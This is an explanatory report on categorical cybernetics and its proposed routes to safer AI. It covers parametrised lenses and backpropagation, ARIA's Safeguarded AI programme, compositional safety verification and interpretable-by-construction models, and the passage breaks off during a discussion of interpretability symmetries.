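# From categorical cybernetics to safer AI: the proposed routes and what each must show

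## Categorical cybernetics and the claim that it can make AI safer

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied mathematics that describes systems which learn and act through feedback, such as a neural network in training or a firm that sets prices against its rivals. It applies category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose, to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. Jules Hedges proposed the name in 2019 and, in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), kept the original definition of cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems. Hedges also acknowledged there that cybernetics researchers over-claimed in the 1960s and 1970s and that the field collapsed.

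The CyberCat Institute began as a research network in 2022 and became a non-profit in 2024. According to CyberCat Institute (2025), the network's goal is to develop the mathematics and show that it is economically useful, preferably by founding companies. On its home page, the institute says its larger mission is to work out how people can govern machines that learn and decide, and to write the programs to do so, in the interest of users and humanity.

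That mission is one version of a claim that several groups now make, that this mathematics, or mathematics close to it, could make artificial intelligence safer. Outsiders find the claim hard to assess because the mathematics is unfamiliar and because the groups mean different things by "safer" and sometimes by "this mathematics".

### Categories, functors and string diagrams

A category is a collection of objects together with processes between them, called morphisms. Any process f from A to B can be followed by any process g from B to C, giving a composite process f;g from A to C. The grouping of composites makes no difference, so (f;g);h equals f;(g;h), and every object has an identity process that changes nothing. In one category that is especially important for machine learning, the objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a morphism from n to m is a smooth function that turns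 a list of n real numbers into a list of m. Other categories have random processes or quantum processes as their morphisms.

A functor is a map from one category to another that respects composition. It sends each object A to an object F(A), and each process f from A to B to a process F(f) from F(A) to F(B), in such a way that

F(f;g) = F(f);F(g)

and identities go to identities. The equation is the reason anyone cares about functors. Whoever knows what F does to the parts can work out what it does to the whole, by composing the answers.

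Many categories also allow processes to run in parallel, and these processes can be drawn as string diagrams. Each box in a string diagram is a process, and each wire is an object. Joining an output wire to an input wire composes two processes, and placing boxes side by side runs them in parallel. Exact rules determine how a diagram can be redrawn without changing the process it represents. For example, if two boxes sit on separate wires, either can slide ahead of the other. Redrawing a diagram by these rules therefore proves that two processes are equal.

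*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), a paper on explainable AI (XAI) from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, combines the three notions to define an AI model. One category contains abstract diagrams with empty boxes, and another contains actual functions or probability distributions. A model is a functor from the first to the second, which fills every box. The same diagram can therefore represent a neural network under one functor and a probabilistic model under another. Tull and colleagues also warn that a neural network can be drawn as a correct string diagram even when its individual neurons mean nothing to anyone.

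### Lenses, and lenses with a parameter

Ordinary composition runs one way, whereas learning needs something to come back. A lens is a two-way process. It has a forward map from inputs X to outputs Y, and a backward map that turns feedback on the output, of type Y', into feedback on the input, of type X':

f : X → Y

f* : X × Y' → X'

The backward map takes the original input as well as the feedback, because the right correction usually depends on what went in. Lenses compose. Suppose that g and g* form a second lens, from Y to Z. The composite sends x forward to g(f(x)). In the other direction it takes feedback z' on the final output, applies g* to get feedback on the middle value f(x), and then applies f* to that:

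(x, z') ↦ f*(x, g*(f(x), z'))

A parametrised lens has one more pair of ports, P and P', for whatever someone can adjust. In a neural network P holds the weights, and in a game it holds a player's strategy. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, define it as a pair of maps:

forward: P × X → Y

backward: P × X × Y' → P' × X'

The backward map returns separate feedback for the parameter and for the process that supplied the input. When two parametrised lenses join end to end, the composite keeps both parameters, and each gets its own feedback.

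### A learner with one weight

The smallest example has a single weight p, an input x and the prediction ŷ = p·x. Write e for the feedback on the prediction, meaning the rate at which the error measure rises as ŷ rises. Calculus then fixes the backward map. A small change in p moves the prediction x times as much, and a small change in x moves it p times as much, so

f*(p, x, e) = (x·e, p·e).

Let p = 1 and x = 2, let the correct answer be y = 6, and measure error by the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)². The prediction is 2 and the loss is 8. The derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is ŷ − y, so e = −4. The minus sign means a slightly higher prediction would have reduced the loss. The backward map turns e into feedback of 2 × (−4) = −8 on the weight and 1 × (−4) = −4 on the input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. On the same input, the learner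 then predicts 3.6 and the loss drops to 2.88.

Cruttwell and colleagues treat the loss and the learning rate as parametrised lenses too, the loss having the correct answer as its parameter. In their set-up the learning rate enters at the far end, so that −4 shrinks to −0.4 before it travels back and −8 to −0.8, and subtracting that from 1 again gives 1.8. (A reader who checks their formula for the derivative of the squared loss will find its two components printed with the signs exchanged.)

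If x is raw data, the feedback of −4 on it usually goes unused. If another learner produced x, the −4 is the feedback on that learner's output. Suppose this upstream learner has weight q = 0.5 and input w = 4, so that x = q·w = 2 as before. By the same rule, the feedback on q is 4 × (−4) = −16, and the feedback on w is 0.5 × (−4) = −2.

To check this, treat the pair as one function. The prediction is p·q·w and the loss is ½(p·q·w − y)². Its derivative with respect to q is

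(ŷ − y) · p · w = (−4) × 1 × 4 = −16,

and its derivative with respect to p is (ŷ − y)·q·w = (−4) × 2 = −8. Both agree with the numbers that came out of the lenses. In the expression for q, the factor (ŷ − y) comes from the loss, p from the downstream learner and w from the upstream one. Multiplying local derivatives along a path in this way is the chain rule of calculus, and composing the lenses carried it out without either learner containing any information about the inside of the other.

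The general statement uses a functor R, which sends each smooth function f to the lens whose forward map is f and whose backward map multiplies the feedback by the transposed matrix of f's partial derivatives. R satisfies R(f;g) = R(f);R(g), which is the chain rule. Applying R to a neural network layer by layer gives backpropagation, the standard procedure for training such networks.

The categorical framework offers generality, but it does not make a network learn anything it would not have learned anyway. Cruttwell and colleagues wrote a Python library based on the framework, trained an image classifier for handwritten digits, and matched the accuracy of an equivalent model in Keras, a mainstream toolkit. They rightly present this as evidence of correctness. Their definition also covers Boolean circuits, where every value is 0 or 1 and ordinary derivatives do not exist, and it separates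 the model, the loss and the update rule so that one can replace any of them.

### What fits the pattern

The argument for studying parametrised lenses in their own right is that many other processes have the same structure, sometimes after lenses are generalised to "optics", in which the forward pass keeps a private memory for the backward pass to use. One example is reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) describes it with an optic that passes states forward and estimates of long-run reward back. The value V(s') of the next state comes back as r + γV(s'), the reward just collected plus a discounted estimate of what follows. Composing with this optic once performs one step of value iteration, a classical algorithm, and the paper recovers several other families of methods as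 special cases. In game theory, moves go forward and payoffs come back. In Bayesian updating, the forward pass turns a hypothesis into a prediction about the data, and the backward pass turns an observation into a revised belief.

A parametrised lens, the structure these systems share, specifies where feedback arrives but not how the system responds to it. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper of the field, notes this gap and fills it separately in each case. It adds an update rule, such as gradient descent, for neural networks, and selection functions for games. A selection function takes the consequences of each available choice and returns the choices a player would accept. A system's goal is therefore added separately, and the lens does not make a good goal more likely than a bad one.

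### The neighbouring theory of systems

Much of the work that people cite when they connect category theory with AI safety belongs to categorical systems theory, not categorical cybernetics. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call the two subjects close relatives, and they share tools. For example, a plain dynamical system can be written as a lens, in which the forward map reads an output off the current state and the backward map takes an input and updates the state. Capucci and colleagues present their parametrised optics as an extension of that idea to systems that one or more agents steer. Categorical cybernetics studies a process together with a controller and an objective, while categorical systems theory studies how to build large systems of any kind out of smaller ones, whether or not any part learns or has a goal. An example of the latter is a model of a power grid that joins generators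 to lines and loads.

The distinction matters because an early list of category-theoretic projects in Safeguarded AI, the largest programme that joins category theory to AI safety, doesn't mention lenses, optics or games. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme with £59 million. The list, in *Category Theorists in AI* by the mathematician John Baez (2025), describes nine projects. Three concern probability, two concern a "double categorical" theory of systems and its logic, and one concerns Petri nets, a diagram language for processes that consume and produce resources. The remaining three cover ways of measuring how far apart behaviours are, a programming language, and philosophy. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on Baez's blog Azimuth, reports that the programme has since narrowed and kept three things, including a general theory for building systems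 out of parts.

The people overlap far more than the topics do. Matteo Capucci, first author of the founding paper on categorical cybernetics, leads one of the nine projects, and Baez lists Hedges among the staff of another ARIA-supported group, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification. Baez remarked in an online thread that most people who work on both AI safety and category theory are involved in the programme (Moby-Dick, Baez and Male, 2026; "Moby-Dick" is a screen name).

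Success in one subject is not automatically evidence for the other, though outsiders understandably treat the two as one. If ARIA's teams prove a power-grid controller safe using a categorical theory of systems, that will be good evidence for applied category theory, but weak evidence that parametrised lenses help with safety, unless the lenses contributed to the proof.

Baez says in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that category theory suits this work because software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify formally. This is a reason to expect good tools, but several more steps are needed to get from good tools to safer AI.

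### Five links between a theorem and less harm

People who fund or evaluate social programmes use the term "theory of change" for the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to produce an outcome. Here the work is mathematics and the outcome is less harm from AI. Any route from one to the other has to pass through something like these links:

1. a mathematical result, which may be a theorem or an exact definition;
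2. a usable tool, meaning software or a method that people other than its inventors can apply;
3. adoption by those who build or oversee AI;
4. a changed system or decision, such as a model with a different design or a release that a regulator stops;
5. less harm than there would otherwise have been.

If each of the five links had an even chance of holding once the one before it held, the whole chain would hold about one time in thirty-two. At 80 per cent per link, it would hold about one time in three. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. A route can also sometimes skip a link. For example, a good definition of "agent" might go straight into a regulation with no software in between. Still, a strong theorem can leave the case for safety weak, because the later links may fail. The links also need different kinds of evidence. A proof is enough for the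 first, but the third needs a named laboratory or regulator that uses the tool for real work.

The parametrised lens is a decent test case. The worked example establishes the first link, and the Python library provides the second. The third link fails because the library only matches Keras's accuracy on handwritten digits, which gives Keras users no reason to switch. Cruttwell and colleagues set out to explain gradient-based learning and did not claim that their work would reduce harm, so this is not a criticism of them.

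The CyberCat Institute has got further along the chain, but in commercial applications. Its software for game-theoretic modelling became a profitable company, 20squares, in 2023, and the institute reports that an international airline is the first major client of a dynamic pricing engine that came out of the network. Tools from this field can therefore find paying users. But pricing for an airline is a different task from overseeing an AI system, so this success is little evidence about the third link as it bears on safety.

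### Four routes

One proposal is to build AI models from parts that people can understand, combined in ways they can also understand. Researchers at Quantinuum take this route, and the company (2024) announced the work of Tull and colleagues as a help in building safer systems, while conceding that everyday use would mean "completely redesigning how machines learn". *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) addresses the related problem of matching a detailed low-level model to a simpler causal one that explains it. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) proposes a more ambitious variant, in which network architectures would provably respect the designer's preferences whatever the network later learns. The post was a pitch for a project that had no funding at the time, and it says that such a system could only be as safe as its internal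 picture of the world is accurate.

ARIA's route checks what an AI produces and leaves its internals alone. A team writes a world model, which formally describes how the relevant environment behaves, and a specification of which behaviours are acceptable. An AI system must then supply a proof certificate, an easily checked mathematical object showing that its design meets the specification in that world model. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now aims to attach numerical guarantees of this sort to whatever code, controllers and models an AI writes. In the May 2026 thesis for *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as a bet on what will let one framework hold many kinds of model at once.

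The Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley that specialises in category theory, has taken a more basic approach. In May 2021 it held a summit with researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* records the view behind this approach, which is that agency, intelligence and control still lack good mathematical abstractions, and that exact definitions would help people reason about dangerous agents.

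The remaining route concerns the institutions around AI. Its main advocate is the CyberCat Institute, whose motto is "Governance and control for the age of AI". The institute's researchers want to use compositional game theory to model the markets, supply chains and rules within which AI systems will act, so that the rules' designers can see in advance how they might fail. One of their proposals starts from the AI-specific worry that economic models rely on clear boundaries between agents, which software that makes decisions for many firms at once may blur.

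## When facts about the parts settle facts about the whole

All four routes rely on drawing conclusions about a whole system from understanding or checking its pieces. This inference often fails, even though smaller pieces are easier to check. Two medicines that are each safe can be dangerous together, and two correct programs can freeze when each waits for the other. Category theory offers an exact statement of when the inference works, and sometimes a way to repair it.

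### Compositional and lax properties

Suppose the morphisms of one category are systems, the morphisms of another are behaviours, and F maps each system to its behaviour. The property given by F is compositional if F is a functor, so that F(f;g) = F(f);F(g). If the property is weight, for example, the composition on the right-hand side is addition.

Many properties that matter for safety satisfy only half of this equation. When behaviours are sets of possible outcomes, mathematicians call F "lax" if

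F(f);F(g) ⊆ F(f;g).

When a property is lax, the whole can do everything predicted from its parts, but it can also do more. A lax property is good enough for finding faults, since any disaster that follows from the parts can happen, but it can't rule faults out.

*Open Petri Nets* (Baez and Master, 2018) gives a small example. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. An open Petri net also has input and output places, so that one net's outputs can be glued to another's inputs. Its reachability relation lists which arrangements of tokens on the inputs can turn into which arrangements on the outputs, with no tokens left elsewhere in the net. A procedure exists for deciding reachability, but it needs at least exponential memory even for a single net, so computing the relation from the net's parts would help a great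 deal.

Suppose two nets, P and Q, share the places B, C and D. P can move tokens from A to B and from C to D, and Q can move them from B to C and from D to E. Together, the nets can move any number of tokens along the route A → B → C → D → E. But composing their separate relations predicts that no token can get from A to E, because P alone moves tokens from A only as far as B, and Q alone delivers tokens to E only if they start at D. The composition misses the route because it only accounts for tokens that cross from P to Q once, and this route crosses twice. If a token in E represented poisonous gas in a control room, combining accurate inspection reports on P and Q in this way could lead inspectors to conclude wrongly that gas couldn't get there from A.

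Baez and Master conjecture that the equation holds exactly for "one-way" nets, where no transition puts tokens into an input place or takes them from an output place. (P breaks this rule by taking tokens from C.) They also prove that a richer description composes exactly for all open Petri nets. This description records every process a net can carry out, including those that start or stop in the middle, and not only what goes in and comes out.

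Whether a property is compositional depends partly on how much one records about each part. But the more one records, the less work the compositional approach saves. At the extreme, one could record everything about each part, and then "composing the behaviours" would just mean building the whole system and looking at it.

### Two stable systems that blow up together

The same failure turns up in systems that change continuously. Let x and y be two quantities with the rates of change

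x′ = −x + ky

y′ = −y + kx

where k is the strength of the connection. If y stays at 0, then x′ = −x, and x decays to 0 from any starting point. The same goes for y if x stays at 0. Each system passes a test on its own whatever k is, because k has no effect until there is something at the other end of the wire.

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

(x + y)′ = (k − 1)(x + y)

(x − y)′ = −(k + 1)(x − y)

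The sum is therefore proportional to e^((k−1)t) and the difference to e^(−(k+1)t). Both die away only if |k| < 1. If x and y both start at 1 and k = 0.5, they fall to about 0.08 after five units of time. At k = 1 they stay at 1 forever, and at k = 2 they reach about 148 after the same five units and keep growing.

One can repair the inference without solving any equations. Let V = x² + y², which is zero when both systems are at rest and positive otherwise. Its rate of change is

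V′ = 2xx′ + 2yy′ = −2V + 4kxy ≤ −2(1 − |k|)V,

where the last step uses the fact that 2|xy| is never more than x² + y². Whenever |k| < 1, V keeps falling towards zero and takes x and y with it. A quantity like V, which is smallest at rest and falls everywhere else, is a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving stability. The argument also works if k drifts over time, as long as |k| stays below some fixed number less than 1.

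Facts about the parts now settle the question, given one extra fact about the connection. That fact might be on a data sheet for two machines in a factory, but for an AI system that writes code and sends messages, it could be hard even to list the connections, let alone bound them.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have had a general version of this repair since 1985, when Amir Pnueli proposed assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component, the checker states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs, then proves that the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) rebuilds the method using lenses.

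Their simplest case is a Moore machine, a plain dynamical system written as a lens, with a forward map v from states to outputs and a backward map u from a state and an input to the next state. The checker picks a set φ of safe states, a set α of acceptable inputs and a set γ of acceptable outputs, and proves two things:

- if s is in φ and i is in α, then u(s, i) is in φ;
- if s is in φ, then v(s) is in γ.

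These statements have the same form as u and v. A machine together with its proof is therefore also a lens, in a category where every set comes with a marked subset. Composing such lenses also composes the proofs.

The wiring between machines is also a lens, and it needs its own check. The guarantees of the inner machines must imply the guarantee for the whole. Together with the assumption about outside inputs, they must also imply every inner machine's assumption. If the wiring passes, the joined system meets its specification. The argument isn't circular even when two machines feed each other and the safety of each depends on the other, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If every state is safe now, every output is acceptable now, so every state is safe one step later, and so on.

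For continuous systems, Capucci and Myers replace the yes-or-no sets with functions that measure distance from rest. A certificate for a system with state x and input a consists of a function φ(x), zero only at rest, and a function α(a), zero only when the input is at its rest value, such that

φ′ ≤ α(a) − φ(x) + λ(φ(x)).

The term λ is an allowance that they call slack, and it can be zero. With no slack, φ falls whenever it is larger than α(a), so small inputs can't push the state far. Control theorists know this property as input-to-state stability. A joined system inherits it under the following hypotheses:

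- every component has a certificate, and the function γ that measures its output never exceeds φ;
- the wiring has a certificate, meaning that the inner assumptions add up to no more than the outer assumption plus some slack κ applied to the inner guarantees, and that the outer guarantee is no larger than the inner ones;
- the outer assumption depends on the outside inputs alone;
- there is enough slack to go round: if Λ is the sum of all the slacks, then r − Λ(r) must still increase without limit as r does.

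The x and y pair shows how these fit together. Take φ = x² for the first system. Then

(x²)′ + x² = −x² + 2kxy = k²y² − (x − ky)² ≤ k²y²,

so x has a certificate with the assumption α = k²y² and no slack. By symmetry, y has one with k²x². Wire them together with no outside input, and the assumptions add up to k²(x² + y²). The wiring therefore needs slack κ(r) = k²r, which leaves (1 − k²)r, and this increases only if |k| < 1. The rule recovers the exact threshold from a separate calculation for each system and one check of the wiring. It does give a weaker result on speed. At k = 0.5 it proves that V shrinks at a rate of at least 0.75, when the direct argument gave 1.

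The answer is this clean because the example is symmetric. Suppose the connection is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, so that x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −y + 0.01x. This pair is stable because the product of the two strengths, 0.1, is below 1. But x² and y² no longer give a proof, since the wiring would need a slack of 100r. Replacing x² with 0.001x² reduces the slack to 0.1r and restores the proof, but nobody could have picked the factor 0.001 by looking at x alone. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that a system is unstable, and finding one that works can require knowledge of the whole system.

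ARIA grants supported both Capucci and Myers, so lenses contribute to at least one result that the agency has paid for. The result is purely theoretical so far, and they leave implementation to future work. It also covers only safety conditions on states, not requirements such as a system eventually doing its job. The result is new mainly because it uses one framework for discrete machines, random processes and differential equations. But their general theorem doesn't cover the Lyapunov case, which they had to construct separately.

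### Danger that arrives by way of a neighbour

Someone has to write down the assumptions for an assume-guarantee proof. In a series of posts on the CyberCat Institute's site, Jade Master, who co-wrote *Open Petri Nets*, starts with someone who owns one machine and cannot control what the neighbouring machines do.

On its own, the machine can move from each state to any of several next states. Given a set A of states, the next-time operator ■ returns every state that the machine can enter one step after being in A. Starting from a set I of initial states, we repeatedly apply ■ and add the resulting states until no new ones appear. This gives the least fixed point μ(■(−) ∪ I), which is the smallest set that contains I and that no step leads out of. The machine is safe if this set lies inside the set P of safe states.

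Suppose a pump has two states, normal and burst, and on its own stays in whichever state it is in. Let I and P both be {normal}. Then ■ sends {normal} to {normal}, so the pump is safe. Next door is a tank, whose only state is full. A normal pump can fill the tank, and a full tank can burst the pump. Master combines all the machines and the links between them into one "total machine", where the calculation runs

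{normal} → {normal, full} → {normal, full, burst}.

The danger takes two steps to arrive, and no test of the pump alone would have found it.

The formula in the post needs a small correction. It requires the whole fixed point of the total machine to lie inside P, but P contains only states of the pump. Under a literal reading, the pump would count as unsafe as soon as it could fill the tank, even if a full tank were harmless. The condition makes sense if one first removes from the fixed point every state that doesn't belong to the pump.

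Master proposes a "global safety poset", an ordering of pairs, each made up of a machine and a set of its states. The pair (x, A) is below (y, B) if every path through the network from x to y carries A into B. The proposed theorem is that machine x is safe among its neighbours exactly when (x, I) is below (x, P). The pump does not meet this condition, because the path from pump to tank and back carries {normal} to {burst}.

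Master calls the proof of this theorem "half-completed". The claim is true with the corrected formula, because x can reach exactly the states that some path from x back to x produces. The ordering isn't strictly a poset, though. Every element of a poset is below itself, and the path through the tank shows that (pump, {normal}) is not below itself.

A bigger problem is that the post doesn't show that a compositional method reduces computation, although it gives the size of the total machine as the reason to use one. A network with a loop has infinitely many paths to check, whereas the step-by-step calculation on a finite total machine always stops. The total machine is also smaller than one might expect, because each of its states is a state of a single agent, so the number of states is the sum of the agents' state counts, not the product. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it leaves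 out any danger that arises only when two neighbours are in particular states at the same moment.

It would take less work to choose a set of permitted states for each machine and check once for each link that it doesn't lead out of those states. This is assume-guarantee reasoning again, and someone still has to find the sets.

### Whether splitting a system up saves work

The best measurements come from probabilistic model checking, where a program computes how likely a modelled system is to reach a given state, or how much reward it will collect on the way. The models are Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which a controller chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. The usual tools store every state explicitly and run out of memory at around a hundred million states.

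*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) gives MDPs entrances and exits and joins them in string diagrams, one after another, side by side or in loops. It looks for a "solution functor" that sends each MDP to its expected reward, but expected reward alone is too little information to define one.

For example, suppose one stage succeeds half the time and then pays 4, so its expected reward is 2. The next stage succeeds 80 per cent of the time and then pays 10, so its expected reward is 8. Both succeed with probability 0.4 and then pay 14, which makes 5.6 for the pair. Now replace the first stage with one that always succeeds and pays 2. Its expected reward is still 2, but the pair is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The same two numbers, 2 and 8, are compatible with different answers. If one also records each stage's probability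 p of success, the expected reward r of the pair is

r = p₁r₂ + r₁p₂,

and this gives 5.6 and 9.6 correctly. Watanabe and colleagues use category theory to work out that this is the extra information they need, and prove that the enriched solution is a functor.

They built a prototype in Python and compared it with PRISM, a standard model checker that treats the system as one piece. The user can also partly divide a system and give the remaining pieces to PRISM. The times below are in seconds, with a limit of 1,200 per run.

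| Benchmark | States | One piece (PRISM) | Partly divided | Fully divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets (four versions) | 250,000 | 56–65 | 1–3 | over 1,200 |
| Patrol5 | 100 million | over 1,200 | 22 | 22 |
| Wholesale5 | 50 million | over 1,200 | 14 | over 1,200 |

Partial division was at least as good as either extreme in every row. Full division failed on Packets because that model's lower layer is large and has no clear structure to exploit. The right depth isn't known in advance, and Watanabe and colleagues suggest starting in the middle.

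Much of the gain comes from solving identical parts once and reusing the answer. The Patrol benchmark models a neighbourhood of buildings, floors and rooms, many of them identical. When the researchers disguised identical parts as different ones, the time to solve one version of Patrol rose from 21 seconds to 42, and then to 83 as they disguised more. They designed these benchmarks themselves, and a system whose parts are all different would gain less.

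A further difficulty is that the best choice inside one part depends on what comes after it. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) describes a component with two exits. One policy reaches the exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another with 0.6 and 0.2. If the chance of eventual success is 0.8 from the first exit and 0.3 from the second, the policies succeed with probabilities 0.37 and 0.54. If those chances are 0.2 and 0.7, the policies succeed with probabilities 0.53 and 0.26, so the first policy becomes the better choice.

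One solution is to keep every policy that might turn out best, together with guaranteed upper and lower bounds on what is achievable. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method built on the model checker Storm. For a chain of 2,000 rooms with 21 million states, checking the model in parts took 11 seconds at a coarse setting and 22 at a fine one, while checking it whole took 258. Checking the whole model ran out of memory at 2,500 rooms, but checking it in parts at the coarse setting still took only 11 seconds at 4,000. Dividing the model doesn't help with short chains. With ten rooms, checking it in parts took at least 10 seconds, compared with 1 second for checking it whole.

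The divided method did badly on grids with doors in both directions. On one with 850,000 states, it reached its 15-minute time limit, while the undivided method finished in 19 seconds. Each room in these grids can have four exits, and the set of possible trade-offs becomes unwieldy with more than three. One of the dice-game models also had an error of 1 at the coarse setting, which for a probability means the result gives no information, though the fine setting reduced the error to 0.0007.

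Loops can also magnify small errors. In an example from the same paper, a component reaches the goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and returns to the start for another try with probability 0.99. The uncertainty about the component is only 0.008, but repeated tries multiply the chance of success by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the whole system's chance of success lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This is a concern for any safety case assembled from approximately correct parts. The paper also gives cases where the error vanishes, for instance when the best policy never enters the poorly understood room.

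The newer algorithm with Pareto caching first estimates how much each exit of a component is worth to the rest of the system, then solves the component for that valuation only. If a similar valuation came up earlier, it reuses the old result with a bound on the error. When the algorithm stops, its answers are correct to the stated precision, but Watanabe and colleagues have not proved that it always stops.

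All these results concern components that run one after another. Watanabe and colleagues leave out components that run at the same time, and expect that these would require a much larger record for each part. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because an AI system and its surroundings act on each other continuously. Earlier work by Kwiatkowska and others handles parallel components using assume-guarantee contracts that people sometimes have to supply by hand.

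### Composition without category theory

In the 2023 work, category theory showed what to record about each part and provided a general construction for handling two-way connections. But the 2024 paper on the Pareto-curve method states that all its definitions and proofs avoid category theory. The speed comes from dividing the problem and reusing answers, which programmers did long before string diagrams.

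Žikelić and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, go further without any categories at all. They split a task into a graph of subtasks, each of which asks a controller to reach one region while avoiding another. For each subtask they train a neural network together with a certificate, a function whose expected value falls as the system runs, much like a Lyapunov function for random systems. Then they combine the guarantees. If three subtasks in a row each succeed with probability at least 0.95, the sequence succeeds with probability at least 0.95³, or about 0.86, provided that each guarantee holds from every state where the previous subtask can end. (Certificates for AI controllers come up again under world models and specifications.)

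This is closer to a working AI system than anything in the categorical papers, since it trains the controllers it certifies. Anyone arguing for category theory in particular therefore needs to show an advantage beyond composition. The best candidate so far is probably Capucci and Myers's single rule for many kinds of system, which could spare engineers from proving a new composition theorem for each kind. To test that, someone would have to build a checker based on the rule and use it on a system that mixes several kinds, such as software that controls a physical process with random faults.

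## What makes a model interpretable by construction

The proposal to build AI from understandable parts rests on four premises:

1. Some model structures are understandable as they stand.
2. Category theory identifies these structures.
3. Developers can build useful AI with them.
4. People who understand a model can prevent it from doing harm.

The third premise requires such models to perform competitively, and whether they can is a question about network architectures. The other premises depend on what it means to understand a model.

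Small rule-based models are good evidence for the first premise. Tull and colleagues discuss a list of rules, taken from Cynthia Rudin, for predicting whether police will arrest someone within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin says the list performs as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system for the same task. Anyone can read the list, and someone who thinks sex shouldn't count can point to the rule that uses it.

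### Names for parts and meanings for values

A string diagram can be correct even if some of its parts mean nothing to anyone, so Tull and colleagues define an interpretation separately, in two layers. An abstract interpretation names the wires and boxes, such as "rain" for a wire or "average rainfall" for a box. A concrete interpretation gives meanings to the values a wire can carry, so that 6 on the rain wire means 6 millimetres. The two must agree wherever both apply. A model is compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has a name that people understand, and ideally every value has a meaning too.

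One of their examples predicts how slippery the floor outside a house will be:

season → rain

season → sprinkler

rain and sprinkler → water on the ground → slipperiness

Tull and colleagues leave the functions open. Suppose that the sprinkler adds 5 mm of water to the rain, and that slipperiness is the depth of water in millimetres divided by 10. Two of the seasons might then look like this:

| Season | Rain | Sprinkler | Water | Slipperiness |
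|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 1 mm | on | 6 mm | 0.6 |
| Autumn | 6 mm | off | 6 mm | 0.6 |

Some explanations depend only on the shape of the diagram. For example, no path leads from the sprinkler to the rain in this model, so changing the sprinkler cannot change the rainfall. Tull and colleagues call this a no-influence argument. Such arguments are rarely available for ordinary neural networks, because every unit in one layer usually feeds every unit in the next.

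Diagram surgery replaces part of the model and recalculates the rest. In the original model, the slipperiness of the floor is 0.6 in both summer and autumn. If the sprinkler is always off, it falls to 0.1 in summer but stays at 0.6 in autumn, so the floor was slippery for different reasons in the two seasons. Nobody could have discovered this by changing only the season, because the final number is the same in both.

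Rewriting replaces pieces of the diagram with equal pieces until only the answer remains. "Autumn" followed by "average rainfall" equals 6 mm, "autumn" followed by the sprinkler box equals "off", 6 mm and "off" give 6 mm of water, and 6 mm of water gives 0.6. In such a small model, rewriting only traces the calculation, but it can do more when general equations hold. In another of the paper's examples, a language model represents each character in a story by a wire and each verb by a box. Suppose its boxes satisfy the rule that anyone who follows a person is in the same place as that person. If Bob is in the kitchen and Alice follows him, rewriting proves that the model will place Alice in the kitchen. Tull and colleagues call rewriting the most speculative of their methods and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to train rich models whose parts satisfy such equations.

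They also warn that explaining a model may not explain the world. Suppose the real sprinkler has a sensor that switches it on whenever there is no rain. If the rain stops in autumn, the model predicts a dry floor, but the real floor has 5 mm of water on it. A readable diagram at least lets someone who knows the house notice the missing arrow from rain to sprinkler.

The mathematics does not supply names like "rain". Tull and colleagues also draw the string diagram of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Its boxes include attention heads, which pass information between words using learned "queries", "keys" and "values". Those terms describe roles in the calculation, but a particular head's queries have no fixed meaning. The diagram is as exact as the one for the slippery floor, yet it explains nothing on its own. Tracing an input through its thousands of unnamed boxes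 only repeats the arithmetic, and a researcher can remove a head and see the output change without being able to say what the head was for.

The second premise is therefore false as it stands. Category theory gives an exact form to an interpretation that someone already has, but it doesn't identify which models have an interpretation. Tull and colleagues accept this, writing that the same kind of model may be interpretable in one situation and not in another. They leave it to the researcher or user to decide which names are meaningful.

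### Understandable to whom

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) see this freedom as a weakness. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, they argue that earlier definitions, including Tull and colleagues', provide no formal way to verify that a model is interpretable and no principles for designing one that is. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries.

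A classifier with two yes-or-no features is enough to illustrate all four. Let x₁ and x₂ be the readings of two smoke detectors in the same room, and let the classifier flag a likely fault when they disagree. Barbiero and colleagues use this formula, without the smoke detectors:

P(fault) = σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β)

The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 if the detectors disagree and 0 if they agree. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. With α = 8 and β = −4, the probability of a fault is 98 per cent when the detectors disagree and 2 per cent when they agree.

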